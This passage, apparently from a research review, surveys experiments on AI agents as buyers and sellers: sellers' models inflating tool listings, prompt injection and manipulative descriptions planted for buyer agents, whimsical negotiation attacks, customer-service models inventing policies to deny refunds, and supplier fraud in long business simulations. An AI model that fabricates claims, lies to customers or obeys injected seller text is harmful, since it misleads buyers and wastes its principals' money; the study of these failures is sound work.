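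The gap in unsupported claims was just as wide. Sellers using the other four models mostly added fields shown in their sample record, and ended with fewer than one unsupported claim per description. The Gemini sellers ended with 4.7 per description on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, about half of their claims. They also copied their most successful competitors, and in one Amazon round, six of the ten descriptions opened with the same sentence.

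The database of sellers' contact details, for example, couldn't answer any of the questions, but in one market with Gemini sellers and Claude Code as the buyer, it won more choices as its seller rewrote the description. The seller first described it as a "Database of scraped sellers", and Claude Code didn't choose it. By the fourth round, the seller was presenting it as a tool for both products and sellers, and it won 10 of the 360 choices. By the sixth, the seller had copied the opening sentence and list of fields from the real product tools, and the database won 17.

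In rounds 8 and 14, the seller went back to an accurate description, and both times sales stopped until it copied the product tools again. In its best round, the database was chosen 53 times. In the markets where the same buyer faced the other four seller models, the database finished with an accurate description and no sales. A false description would probably have won those sellers some business.

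### What it cost the buyers

Growing claims did little harm to buyers under four of the five seller models. Each range in the table covers the two buyer agents, and all figures below the first row are averages over the last five rounds.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Questions answered, Amazon | Questions answered, Instagram | Choices won by the most capable tool, Amazon | Choices won by the most capable tool, Instagram |
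|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 87–89% | 74–80% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92% | 78–92% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–93% | 89–92% | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94% | 90–93% | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90% | 75% | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29–31% | 40% | 11% | 16% |

In 11 of the 16 markets without Gemini sellers, buyers answered more questions than with the vendors' descriptions. A list of specific fields is more useful than a vague promise of complete data, and most of the added claims were true enough to help buyers identify the capable tools. A registry that banned AI-written listings would lose this benefit.

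With Gemini sellers, buyers' average success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. The Amazon result was close to the 28% expected from random choice. The descriptions had become so similar that they no longer helped buyers choose, and buyers took the first tool listed for 61–79% of the questions, compared with 8–25% under the other seller models. Between a quarter and two fifths of the questions went to tools that could answer fewer than one in ten questions. If every call costs two cents whether or not it works, the drop on Amazon raises the price of a successful answer from 2.2 cents to 6.7 cents.

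This is close to what cheap-talk theory predicts, but only one model in five produced it. Sellers had the same incentive to exaggerate in every market, and buyers were no better protected in the markets that went well, where they depended on the sellers' models exaggerating less.

The most capable tool often lost business even where buyers still chose capable tools. Its share of choices fell by at least 10 percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of platform and seller model. Under the four restrained models, nearly all of the lost choices went to other capable tools. Results also differed widely between buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, the most capable tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's. A vendor that improves its tool can't be sure of winning more customers, which weakens the incentive to improve it.

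### One sentence about accuracy

Tang and colleagues reran two of the Amazon markets for ten rounds, adding a sentence to the sellers' instructions that told them to describe "only what your tool actually returns" and not to claim other fields. With Gemini sellers, buyers' success in rounds 5 to 9 averaged 94%, compared with 41% without the sentence. Unsupported claims fell from 3.9 to 0.8 per description. The Gemini sellers had the same information in both cases, so they could evidently tell what their tools returned.

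Telling Gemini sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected had the opposite effect, lowering success to 30% and raising unsupported claims to 5.4. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its buyers answered 92–93% of the questions throughout.

The improvement with Gemini is impressive, but the vendor writes the seller agent's instructions, and a vendor with a useless tool gains from leaving the sentence out. Buyers and registries normally can't see whether it is there. Tang and colleagues add that similar sentences have not reliably prevented fabrication in other simulated markets. The model's developer is better placed to act, by training the model to be honest toward people it isn't working for and testing it as a seller before release.

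### From the experiment to real registries

The experiment measured how much harm descriptions can do when buyers have no other information. Tang and colleagues hid prices, vendor names, usage figures and the tools' input requirements so that any change in the buyers' choices could only come from the descriptions. A real buyer usually sees at least some of this information. From the input requirements alone, buyers could have learned that the contact database can't look up an individual product, because it searches by product category and the seller's country.

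The buyers also couldn't learn from failed choices or try another tool, because each question opened a new session that ended as soon as the buyer called a tool. Real agents can notice a missing field and try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an agent that made up to three attempts would answer 66% of its questions (1 − 0.7³), though it would pay for more calls. An agent that kept a list of failed tools would soon do better.

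Failure is easy to notice only when a tool returns nothing. Tang and colleagues checked whether each field contained the expected type of data, such as digits where a number belonged, but not whether the value was correct. A tool that invented plausible numbers would have passed, so the experiment provides little evidence about sellers of fabricated data.

Every market had ten sellers using the same model, whereas a real registry would have a mixture. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if one seller exaggerated and the other nine were restrained. The exaggerating seller might do less damage, because the other descriptions would still be informative, or it might take a large share of the business and push the others to imitate it.

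Tang and colleagues also shuffled the list for every question, so the buyers' habit of taking the first tool amounted to choosing at random. In a real registry, the harm from this habit would depend on how the operator ranks the tools.

The baseline results are somewhat reassuring about Apify in September 2026. With real vendors' descriptions, buyers did nearly as well on Amazon as they could have, and they never chose any of the tools that could answer almost nothing. But these were twenty of the store's most popular tools, and the listings of obscure ones may be less accurate.

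### Publishing performance records

Tang and colleagues propose that platforms accompany each tool's description with a record of which fields the tool returns. A store that runs its vendors' tools can already see this information, and buyers could use it to verify sellers' claims. Nobody has tested this in the market, so its effect on buyers' choices is unknown.

Testing the tools was cheap in this experiment, at $8.94 for 600 runs, or about a cent and a half each. But Tang and colleagues had to write the inputs by hand and set rules for grading the output, and a registry with thousands of tools would have to repeat the tests whenever a vendor changed its software.

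A registry could avoid this work by using records of customers' own calls, but those records are easier to distort. A tool that only covers bestsellers would have an excellent record if its customers only asked about bestsellers. A seller could also call its own tool thousands of times on easy requests. Running the same random set of requests on every tool would prevent both problems. New tools would still start without a record, and a record of which fields a tool returns wouldn't show whether the values are correct.

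How the registry displays the performance record may matter as much as what the record contains. In Wang's experiments, sales text beside accurate fields cut nano's correct choices from 88% to 75%, so the record might help less if the seller's praise stays next to it. A good test would be to rerun the market with Gemini sellers, showing buyers both the record and the description in one version and only the record in another.

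## Simulated marketplaces with AI buyers and AI sellers

Simulated marketplaces cover more of the purchase than the experiments with real tools, where buyer agents picked from a list and never exchanged messages with sellers. In these simulations, buyer agents search, ask questions, receive offers and pay, while seller agents answer and bargain. Researchers can check whether manipulation still works on a buyer that can ask for more information. They can also change the market's rules, for instance by adding deposits, and count how often sellers cheat.

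### Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Its larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and invented contractors in another. Each customer wants one to three items, such as particular dishes, and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. Search results contain only names and descriptions, so the buyer agent has to message businesses to learn their prices and extras.

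A purchase is worth twice the average price of the items if it meets every requirement, and nothing if it misses any. Suppose the dishes cost $20 on average and the customer needs parking. A restaurant that has parking and charges $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. One that charges $15 but has no parking leaves the customer $15 worse off, so a buyer that looks only at prices will do badly.

The commercial models did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items. When the search returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But in the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however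 many they found. All the listings in this test were honest, but the result suggests that a seller who floods a registry with duplicates could harm even buyers who don't pick one.

### False claims and planted instructions

To test whether sellers could manipulate AI buyers, Bansal and colleagues let some businesses change their descriptions.

| Version | What the description contained |
|---|---|
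| Control | An ordinary, honest description |
| False credentials | Invented awards and certifications |
| Fake popularity | Invented customer numbers, rankings and reviews |
| Fear of rivals | Warnings that competitors were unsafe or a waste of money |
| Basic prompt injection | Text posing as a system instruction to choose this business |
| Strong prompt injection | Text posing as an emergency alert, with false reports that rivals had closed or were under investigation |

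GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were very vulnerable to manipulation. Prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business. False credentials and fake popularity also brought it extra payments, especially from the two small models.

The five tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Qwen3-14B, another open model, rarely paid manipulators, but mainly because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

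The better models' resistance is encouraging, but the researchers wrote each tactic in advance as a fixed text, and a real seller could keep trying new versions.

### Why the first offer usually wins

Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which sellers could exploit without deceiving anyone. When several businesses sent offers, the buyer agents accepted the first one 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had ignored the manipulative descriptions, accepted the first offer every time in some tests.

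Offers arrive one by one as messages, and a buyer can pay or wait for the next. Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable if the others are likely to be no better. But if buyers always do this, sellers have little reason to make better offers, because a lower price may never affect the choice if it arrives second. With GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, the least extreme case, buyers chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A contractor who moved from third to first would more than quadruple its sales at the same price and quality.

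Speed may also conflict directly with quality. A seller agent that checks whether it can meet the customer's requirements will probably reply later than one that immediately sends a standard offer. But the standard offer is more likely to miss a requirement, which would make the purchase worthless to the customer.

This bias may partly explain why buyers do worse with longer lists. Bansal and colleagues suggest that buyers with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, so the earliest offers are more likely to be poor.

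A marketplace could remove the advantage of early offers by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. The stronger models would probably not favor any position in the list. When GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash searched among three identical businesses, they chose each about equally often, wherever it appeared in the results. Qwen3-4B might replace its bias toward early offers with a bias toward the third position, since it chose the third business 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors.

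### Thirty thousand negotiating strategies

Tests that use fixed texts cover only the attacks that researchers think of. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) generated a much larger set at Microsoft for *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*. They had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from international treaties to neural networks, into about 12 negotiating strategies, or roughly 30,000 in total. Some strategies were to cite invented laws that capped the price, or to claim that a payment system was mathematically unable to pay more. Others recast the negotiation as a rescue or a hostage crisis.

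Huang and colleagues gave these strategies to buyers, and the agents that lost money were sellers. In each negotiation, the seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 would benefit both sides. They counted a loss when the seller accepted less than $4 a bean, which is worse than walking away.

Neither side took a loss in 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.1 without the strategies. Against buyers with the strategies, GPT-5.1 lost money as a seller in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect the strange arguments worked because safety training covers manipulation that people would recognise or fall for, so the models had no learned response to these arguments.

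The paper goes too far when it compares the 0.5% figure to a shopping agent that loses money on one transaction in 200, because no buyer lost money to these strategies in the experiment. The seller in this game could only deal with one buyer or keep its beans, while a buyer can often turn to other sellers. The figure also assumes that every opponent uses a strategy designed to exploit the agent.

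The averages may understate the danger, because an attacker could reuse only the strategies that worked. If each of the 30,000 strategies ran once against GPT-5.1, a 0.5% loss rate would mean about 150 successes. Some of those may have succeeded by luck, so it is unclear how well they would work a second time.

### Buyers that close the deal but pay too much

In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a buyer agent negotiates with a seller agent over one product for up to ten rounds. Each side has a private price limit. The score is 1 if the buyer pays the lowest price the seller would accept, and 0 if it pays the most its principal would pay. If the seller would take $60 and the principal would pay $100, a price of $80 scores 0.5.

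The tests covered GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All four almost always reached a deal, but their scores were near zero, which means they paid almost the most their principals would accept. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly in 95% of tasks. The other three usually took the right steps, such as making counteroffers, but still got a poor price about 90% of the time. Telling the agents to push for the best outcome helped only a little. GPT-5.4's score improved the most, by 0.12, which would save $4.80 in the example.

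The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, and it captured nearly everything even when the buyer was the same model with a higher reasoning setting. A less capable model therefore can't be the only reason the buyers did poorly. The seller made the first offer, always above the buyer's limit, which may have raised the final price. A real buyer could also ask a competitor for a quote, which this test didn't allow.

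Microsoft then gave the sellers manipulative tactics, including whimsical ones. The buyers sometimes refused to deal with these sellers, but when they did negotiate, they gained about as little as they had with ordinary sellers. Their scores had almost no room to fall, so this result doesn't show that they resisted manipulation. It suggests that poor bargaining can hurt a principal as much as an attack.

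### Sellers that lie without an instruction to lie

A buyer may also need the seller to be honest after the sale, for example when the buyer asks for a refund. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents for companies that would prefer not to pay what they owed. The 112 cases covered eight areas, including refunds, billing disputes, insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 of them, the customer was entitled to what they asked for.

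To separate lies from mistakes, Liu and colleagues first asked each model what the customer was owed, with no customer present and no business incentive. They scored the conversation with the customer only if the model had answered correctly. In one condition, the model then received a private business goal that favoured the company, but no instruction to lie. In another, it received instructions to deny the claim and give a false explanation.

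The table shows how often some of the models lied, averaged over customers with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

| Model | Business goal only | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

Across the 18 models, the average was about 25% when sellers had only a business goal and 69% when they were told to lie. Inventing a company policy was a very common method. As in the markets for real tools, results varied greatly with the model the seller used.

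The customers in this study were also agents, and they could look up the real policy at any time. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. The researchers designed the trusting customers to check less, so the exact gap is weak evidence about real buyers. The results still illustrate a simple precaution, which is for a buyer agent to read the written policy whenever a seller refuses a refund, however friendly the seller has been.

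In a separate test on a few open models, training on honest conversations reduced lying, and training that rewarded outcomes favoring the company didn't clearly increase it. But a company that wants to pay out less can choose a model without the honesty training.

### A market where sellers can stake money on their claims

Changing the rules of the market may protect buyers without requiring control over the sellers' models. Lei and colleagues tested whether warrants, refundable stakes that sellers lose if a buyer proves a claim false, reduce cheating. Ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller chose the real and advertised quality of its products, and the platform set the price based on the advertised quality.

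| What the seller does | Production cost | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |
| Does the same with a warrant, and the buyer challenges it | $2 | $8 | −$2 | $3 |

Lei and colleagues ran two versions of the market five times each. In one, buyers could rely only on the sellers' ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach an $8 warrant to a claim of high quality, and a challenge cost the buyer $1.

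With ratings alone, 13% of sales were deceptive, an average of 45.8 out of 357 per run. With warrants available, the share fell to 3%, or 14 out of 462. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain almost doubled, from $776 to $1,485.

Most of the buyers' extra gain, about $594, came from 149 additional honest sales of high-quality products. Having 32 fewer deceptive sales, at a loss of $4 each, saved them about $127. Sellers in the warrant market used about 92% of their production budgets, compared with 64% in the other market. It isn't obvious why warrants would make sellers produce more, since buyers in both markets bought everything on offer.

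The remaining 14 deceptive sales per run also seem to have gone unpunished, since they earned sellers $84, the full $6 each. Either the sellers left those products without a warrant or the buyers never challenged them successfully.

A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale in both markets and never offered a warrant, because buyers didn't avoid products without one. The seller agents were far more honest. The warrants may have worked partly because the sellers' instructions in the warrant market included a warning that misleading claims could lead to a penalty. So it's hard to say how much of the improvement would last if sellers learned from experience that they could cheat without a warrant. A buyer agent that rejects claims of high quality without a warrant would make the mechanism much more robust, but this experiment didn't test one.

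Ratings had the weaknesses that economic theory predicts. In the ratings-only market, sellers replaced a damaged reputation with a new one about 11 times per run. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers to imagine a final round, after which their reputations would disappear, every seller said it would switch to low quality.

Lei and colleagues also posted messages about financial trouble in a channel that the sellers could read. Warrants reduced deceptive sales from 7.4 per run to zero when the messages were about higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1 when they were about debt. Warrants made little difference when the message was about a price war, with 9.8 deceptive sales without them and 8 with them. Results varied so much between runs that this exception might be due to chance. The price war also existed only in the message, because the platform still fixed every price.

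### Penalties when the platform can't check the truth

A warrant works only if someone can establish whether a claim was false. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform whose only evidence is complaints. Some come from buyers a seller misled, and others from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake.

Yang and colleagues simulated a market in which 30 merchant agents sold products from real brand catalogues. Each agent received its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, then wrote a listing. They measured fabrication as the share of added features that were missing from the product's full record. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

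When AI merchants under competitive pressure were also instructed to be honest, their fabrication rate was still 63–80%. However, these merchants had conflicting instructions. One version of the competitive instruction said that beating rivals was the only objective, and another told merchants to ignore generic disclaimers. The result shows that a sales instruction can override an honesty instruction, but not how often merchants would fabricate features if their vendors simply asked for accurate listings.

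Sellers benefited from inventing product features because buyers favored listings that included them. In a separate test, the same four models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. They preferred the listing with invented features in at least 80% of choices, and Llama did so almost every time. Their instructions were to judge value from the listed features and the price, and they had no way to verify either listing.

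The proposed penalty lowers a merchant's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate that the platform forgives, r is the current reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform forgives rates up to 7.5%. An honest merchant with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing, while one with a 20% rate is penalised for the excess 12.5 percentage points.

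The penalty is larger for merchants with a high reputation because buyers in this model check a trusted seller's claims less and so complain less often. With Yang and colleagues' value for λ of about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero.

Honest merchants kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under five alternatives. This is mostly because the threshold was set above the rate of mistaken complaints. A real platform would have to estimate that rate, and Yang and colleagues' method for doing so assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market.

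The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They fabricated less only when the researchers followed each drop in reputation with a note saying that a recent change to the listing had hurt sales and telling the merchant to undo it. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. When the penalty note stayed in the merchant's memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. When it didn't, merchants went back to fabricating once their reputation recovered.

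These results weaken the common economic assumption that a seller will adjust once dishonesty becomes unprofitable. An AI merchant may not connect a fall in sales with its false claim. A platform could send the note along with the new rating, but the vendor controls the merchant agent and could filter out the note. Lower ratings would still divert some customers from a dishonest merchant that never improved. However, the comparison of penalty rules doesn't show how well the penalty alone would protect buyers, because all the merchants in it received the note.

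A seller could also fabricate just enough to keep complaints below the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would mislead about 2% of buyers under their standard assumptions, 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints rose to 20%. The penalty stops working when misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones, as may happen with data files that contain a few invented rows.

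### Imaginary goods, fixed instructions and older models

The simulations mostly leave out the hardest part of catching a dishonest seller, finding out what it delivered. In Lei and colleagues' market, buyers learn the true quality of each product immediately and for free. Yang and colleagues assume a probability that a misled buyer will complain. In the Magentic Marketplace, the purchase ends with the payment, so a restaurant can't take the money and fail to serve the meal. These studies can therefore show how sellers respond to a given risk of being caught, but not how large that risk would be for sellers of real data or software.

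The rates of deception in these simulations also depend on the sellers' instructions. Lei and colleagues told sellers to maximise profit and let them advertise any quality, whatever they produced. A real vendor might ask its agent to be accurate, or might give it much worse instructions than any researcher used. Differences between models given the same instructions, as in Liu and colleagues' study, are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

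Several of the models tested are now old. The market with warrants used only GPT-4o, so its results may not carry over to newer agents, which could be more honest or better at finding profitable ways to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood five kinds of text, but its successors may not withstand new ones. The evidence of poor bargaining is more recent, since it includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

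Most of the buyers also had no history with their sellers. Bansal and colleagues' agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, and each negotiation in SocialReasoning-Bench was separate. A buyer that remembered a bad delivery could refuse to buy from that seller again, but researchers can only test this in trials where the same agent keeps buying for months of simulated time.

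## Long trials in which an agent manages a purchasing budget

Researchers have let one agent run a business for months, usually in a simulation and sometimes with real money, to find out whether agents learn from bad purchases. Because the agent also has to sell what it buys, these trials give some idea of how much bad purchases affect overall profit.

### A year of trading with 576 suppliers

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year. Most of the team work at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, and they based the market on data from its shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall.

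Each agent starts with ¥100,000 and tries to end the year with as much money as possible. It can run up to four shops at once, and it chooses the products, bargains with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and deals with returns. Of the 576 suppliers, 424 are honest and 152, or 26%, are fraudulent. Every product category has at least seven honest suppliers and two fraudulent ones. A supplier search gives the agent names, contact details and categories, but no prices or ratings.

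The agent pays for stock in full as soon as it agrees a deal, but the revenue from a sale clears nine days after shipping. If its bank account stays negative for ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. The agent also can't remember the whole year, because the system deletes the oldest parts of its work record when the record gets too long. From the deleted parts, it keeps only what it has saved in up to 20 notes.

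Fan and colleagues split each supplier into a program and a language model. The program sets every price and concession, and decides whether to accept an offer or walk away. The language model then puts the decision into words, and the system refuses any deal at a price the program didn't offer. If the language model made the decisions, a persuasive agent might talk it into selling below cost, and prices would vary by chance between runs. Because the program makes them instead, two agents that take exactly the same actions get the same prices, although the wording of the messages may differ.

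In one negotiation, for example, a supplier asked ¥149.81 for a product that shoppers would buy for about ¥199.75. The supplier's secret minimum was ¥101.27, so the two sides were bargaining over ¥98.48. A buyer that accepted the opening price would have kept about half of that. On average, the models kept between 60% and 81% with honest suppliers. The program also concedes less to a buyer that gives way quickly.

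Fraudulent suppliers bargain through the same kind of program and follow one of five scripts.

| Stage | Scam | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | Membership fee | Asks the buyer to join a paid programme for ¥1,000 |
| Before the deal | Empty discount | Promises a discount that never arrives |
| Before the deal | False urgency | Presses the buyer to order quickly |
| After the deal | Short delivery | Sends 60–70% of the quantity the buyer paid for |
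| After the deal | Defective goods | Sends stock that customers return at least 40% of the time |

In the first three scams, the supplier also raises its secret minimum price to as much as 1.5 times the honest level, so any deal is overpriced. The price still falls within the range an honest supplier might quote, and only the messages contain warning signs. In the last two, the supplier charges ordinary prices and writes like an honest one, so the buyer can't detect the fraud until the goods arrive. All fraudulent suppliers hold out longer in bargaining than even the toughest honest ones, a clue that an agent misses if it accepts early.

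### How much went to fraudulent suppliers

Fan and colleagues measure fraud avoidance as the share of an agent's spending on orders that went to fraudulent suppliers. An agent that spent ¥500,000 on stock, including ¥50,000 with fraudulent suppliers, would score 10%. The actual loss is smaller, because these suppliers usually send something of value. If every fraudulent supplier in this example delivered 65% of each order, the missing goods would be worth ¥17,500.

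Each model ran the year five times. The table shows averages over the five runs for half of the 18 entries. GLM 5.2 appears twice, once at each of two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Final assets | Standard deviation of final assets | Share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Rank on fraud avoidance | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 18.5% | 16 | 0 |
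| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | ¥188,000 | 3.5% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥689,000 | 16.6% | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 5.4% | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | ¥111,000 | 6.1% | 7 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2, high effort | ¥301,000 | ¥124,000 | 2.0% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | ¥111,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2, maximum effort | ¥115,000 | ¥71,000 | 19.7% | 17 | 0 |
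| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | ¥11,000 | 20.1% | 18 | 4 |

Every model paid some money to fraudulent suppliers. A buyer that divided its spending evenly among all the suppliers would have paid about 26% of it to fraudulent ones, so even the worst model did somewhat better than chance.

The models approached fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to those suppliers' share of the supplier list. The models differed in how often they went on to buy. Claude Opus 4.7 placed an order after 4.0% of these approaches, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so after 31.7%. Negotiations that were completed almost always ended in a deal, so the models with low rates avoided fraud mainly by abandoning negotiations. The spending figures aren't enough to tell whether these models recognised a scam or just gave up on a supplier that wouldn't lower its price.

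Defective lots accounted for 53.4% of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers, and short deliveries accounted for the next largest share. The models paid membership fees only three times in all 90 runs. They were good at refusing unusual requests for money but much worse at dealing with suppliers whose messages looked normal.

Counting the goods reveals a short delivery. The count comes too late to protect the first payment, which the agent has already made in full, but it could keep the agent from paying that supplier again. Defects are harder to trace to a supplier because the warehouse pools stock of the same product from different suppliers. If half the stock comes from an honest supplier with a 10% return rate and half from a fraudulent one with a 40% rate, the agent sees a combined rate of 25%. It could tell the suppliers' return rates apart by buying each product from one supplier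 at a time.

The agents often went back to suppliers that had cheated them. They made 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, and 943 of these were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. At least half of those 943 deals, or about two fifths of the total, must have been repeat orders. Some agents may have reordered before the first batch arrived or before customers began returning it, but many must have had time to notice the fraud.

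Experience didn't seem to help the agents much. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on, possibly because suppliers in the simulation retire after a hidden number of orders, so an agent that has found a good supplier eventually has to look for another. But the agents also learned little about prices. Fan and colleagues compared what each agent paid on repeat orders from honest suppliers with a random reordering of its own past prices. Sixteen of the models did worse than the random order, so they tended to lose discounts they had already won. They used their notes in only 2.1% of their actions.

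### Profit can hide fraud

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its starting money by 14 and finished far ahead of every other model, but it ranked 16th of 18 on fraud avoidance. It paid fraudulent suppliers about fifty times as much as Qwen3.5-Plus did, which had the worst percentage on that measure but ran a much smaller business.

Fraud can reduce profit without causing a visible loss. Suppose an agent pays ¥130 each for 100 units that it can sell for ¥200. If all of them arrive, it makes ¥7,000 before other costs. If only 65 arrive, it sells them for ¥13,000, exactly what it paid, so its balance shows no loss even though the short delivery has wiped out its profit. An inflated price is even easier to miss, because an agent that pays ¥152 instead of ¥130 still makes ¥48 on every unit.

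A principal who looks only at the final balance would therefore consider GPT-5.6 Sol the best purchasing agent in the study. It may well be the best choice for running a shop, because it sold so much that the fraud hardly mattered. The same buying behavior could be much more expensive for a company that buys for its own use, which has no retail margin to offset the losses.

Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, usually because the agent bought stock it couldn't sell. Fraud didn't cause these failures. In two runs, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before it had received any revenue. A spending limit tied to recent sales would probably have helped these agents more than a fraud detector.

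### How reliable the fraud rankings are

For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation of the fraud share across the five runs was larger than its average. With only five runs, a model with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 22%, which includes the average of every model in the study. Repeating the experiment could easily change most of the ranks in the middle of the table.

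A few large orders can produce this much variation. A model that paid fraudulent suppliers nothing in four runs and 50% of its budget in the fifth would average 10%, the same as a model that paid them 10% every time, though a principal might care a lot about the difference.

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable. Its share averaged 0.12% over five runs, so it can't have exceeded 0.6% in any of them. The result for GLM 5.2 is less reliable, since it ranked second at one effort setting and 17th at the other. More reasoning might make this model worse at avoiding fraud, but chance could explain much of the gap.

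The profit ranking is more reliable at the top, where the ¥626,000 gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 is large compared with the variation between runs. However, all 90 runs used the same suppliers and calendar of events, so the order might differ in another market. The Alibaba team also designed the test, and its own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came first on it for learning from earlier prices. The team has published its code, so others can check the result.

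The suppliers' scripts are also fixed, so a supplier whose membership fee fails never tries something else.

### Suppliers that can improvise

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers and negotiating with them by email. Language models write the suppliers' replies, so the suppliers can improvise. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added adversarial suppliers to the original test, and a model's score is its average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes supplier tactics that include unreasonable prices and bait-and-switch offers.

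Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". The same scam almost never worked in E-Commerce Bench, where the fee was fixed at about 1% of the starting money. A supplier that can keep talking and raise its demands seems more dangerous than one with a fixed request, although a single run is little evidence.

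Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes the difference between the two models to a change in training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, then found that this training contributed to dishonest behaviour by the model. It removed the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 ended the year with an average of $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

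E-Commerce Bench supports part of this account. Opus 4.8 also sent more of its spending to fraudulent suppliers there, 5.4% compared with 0.1% for Opus 4.7, but it finished the simulation with almost twice as much money. The financial effect of being easy to cheat depends on how much a supplier can take in one deal and on how well the agent does everything else.

Opus 4.8 outperformed its predecessor on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, but a company that upgraded its buyer agent because of those results would have made its purchasing less safe.

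More reasoning didn't help Opus 4.8 either. At "High" effort instead of the maximum, it finished with a balance of $5,787. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its history more often and lost more information. At maximum effort, it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. For an agent that buys repeatedly, a short, reliable record of suppliers may help more than longer reasoning about each purchase.

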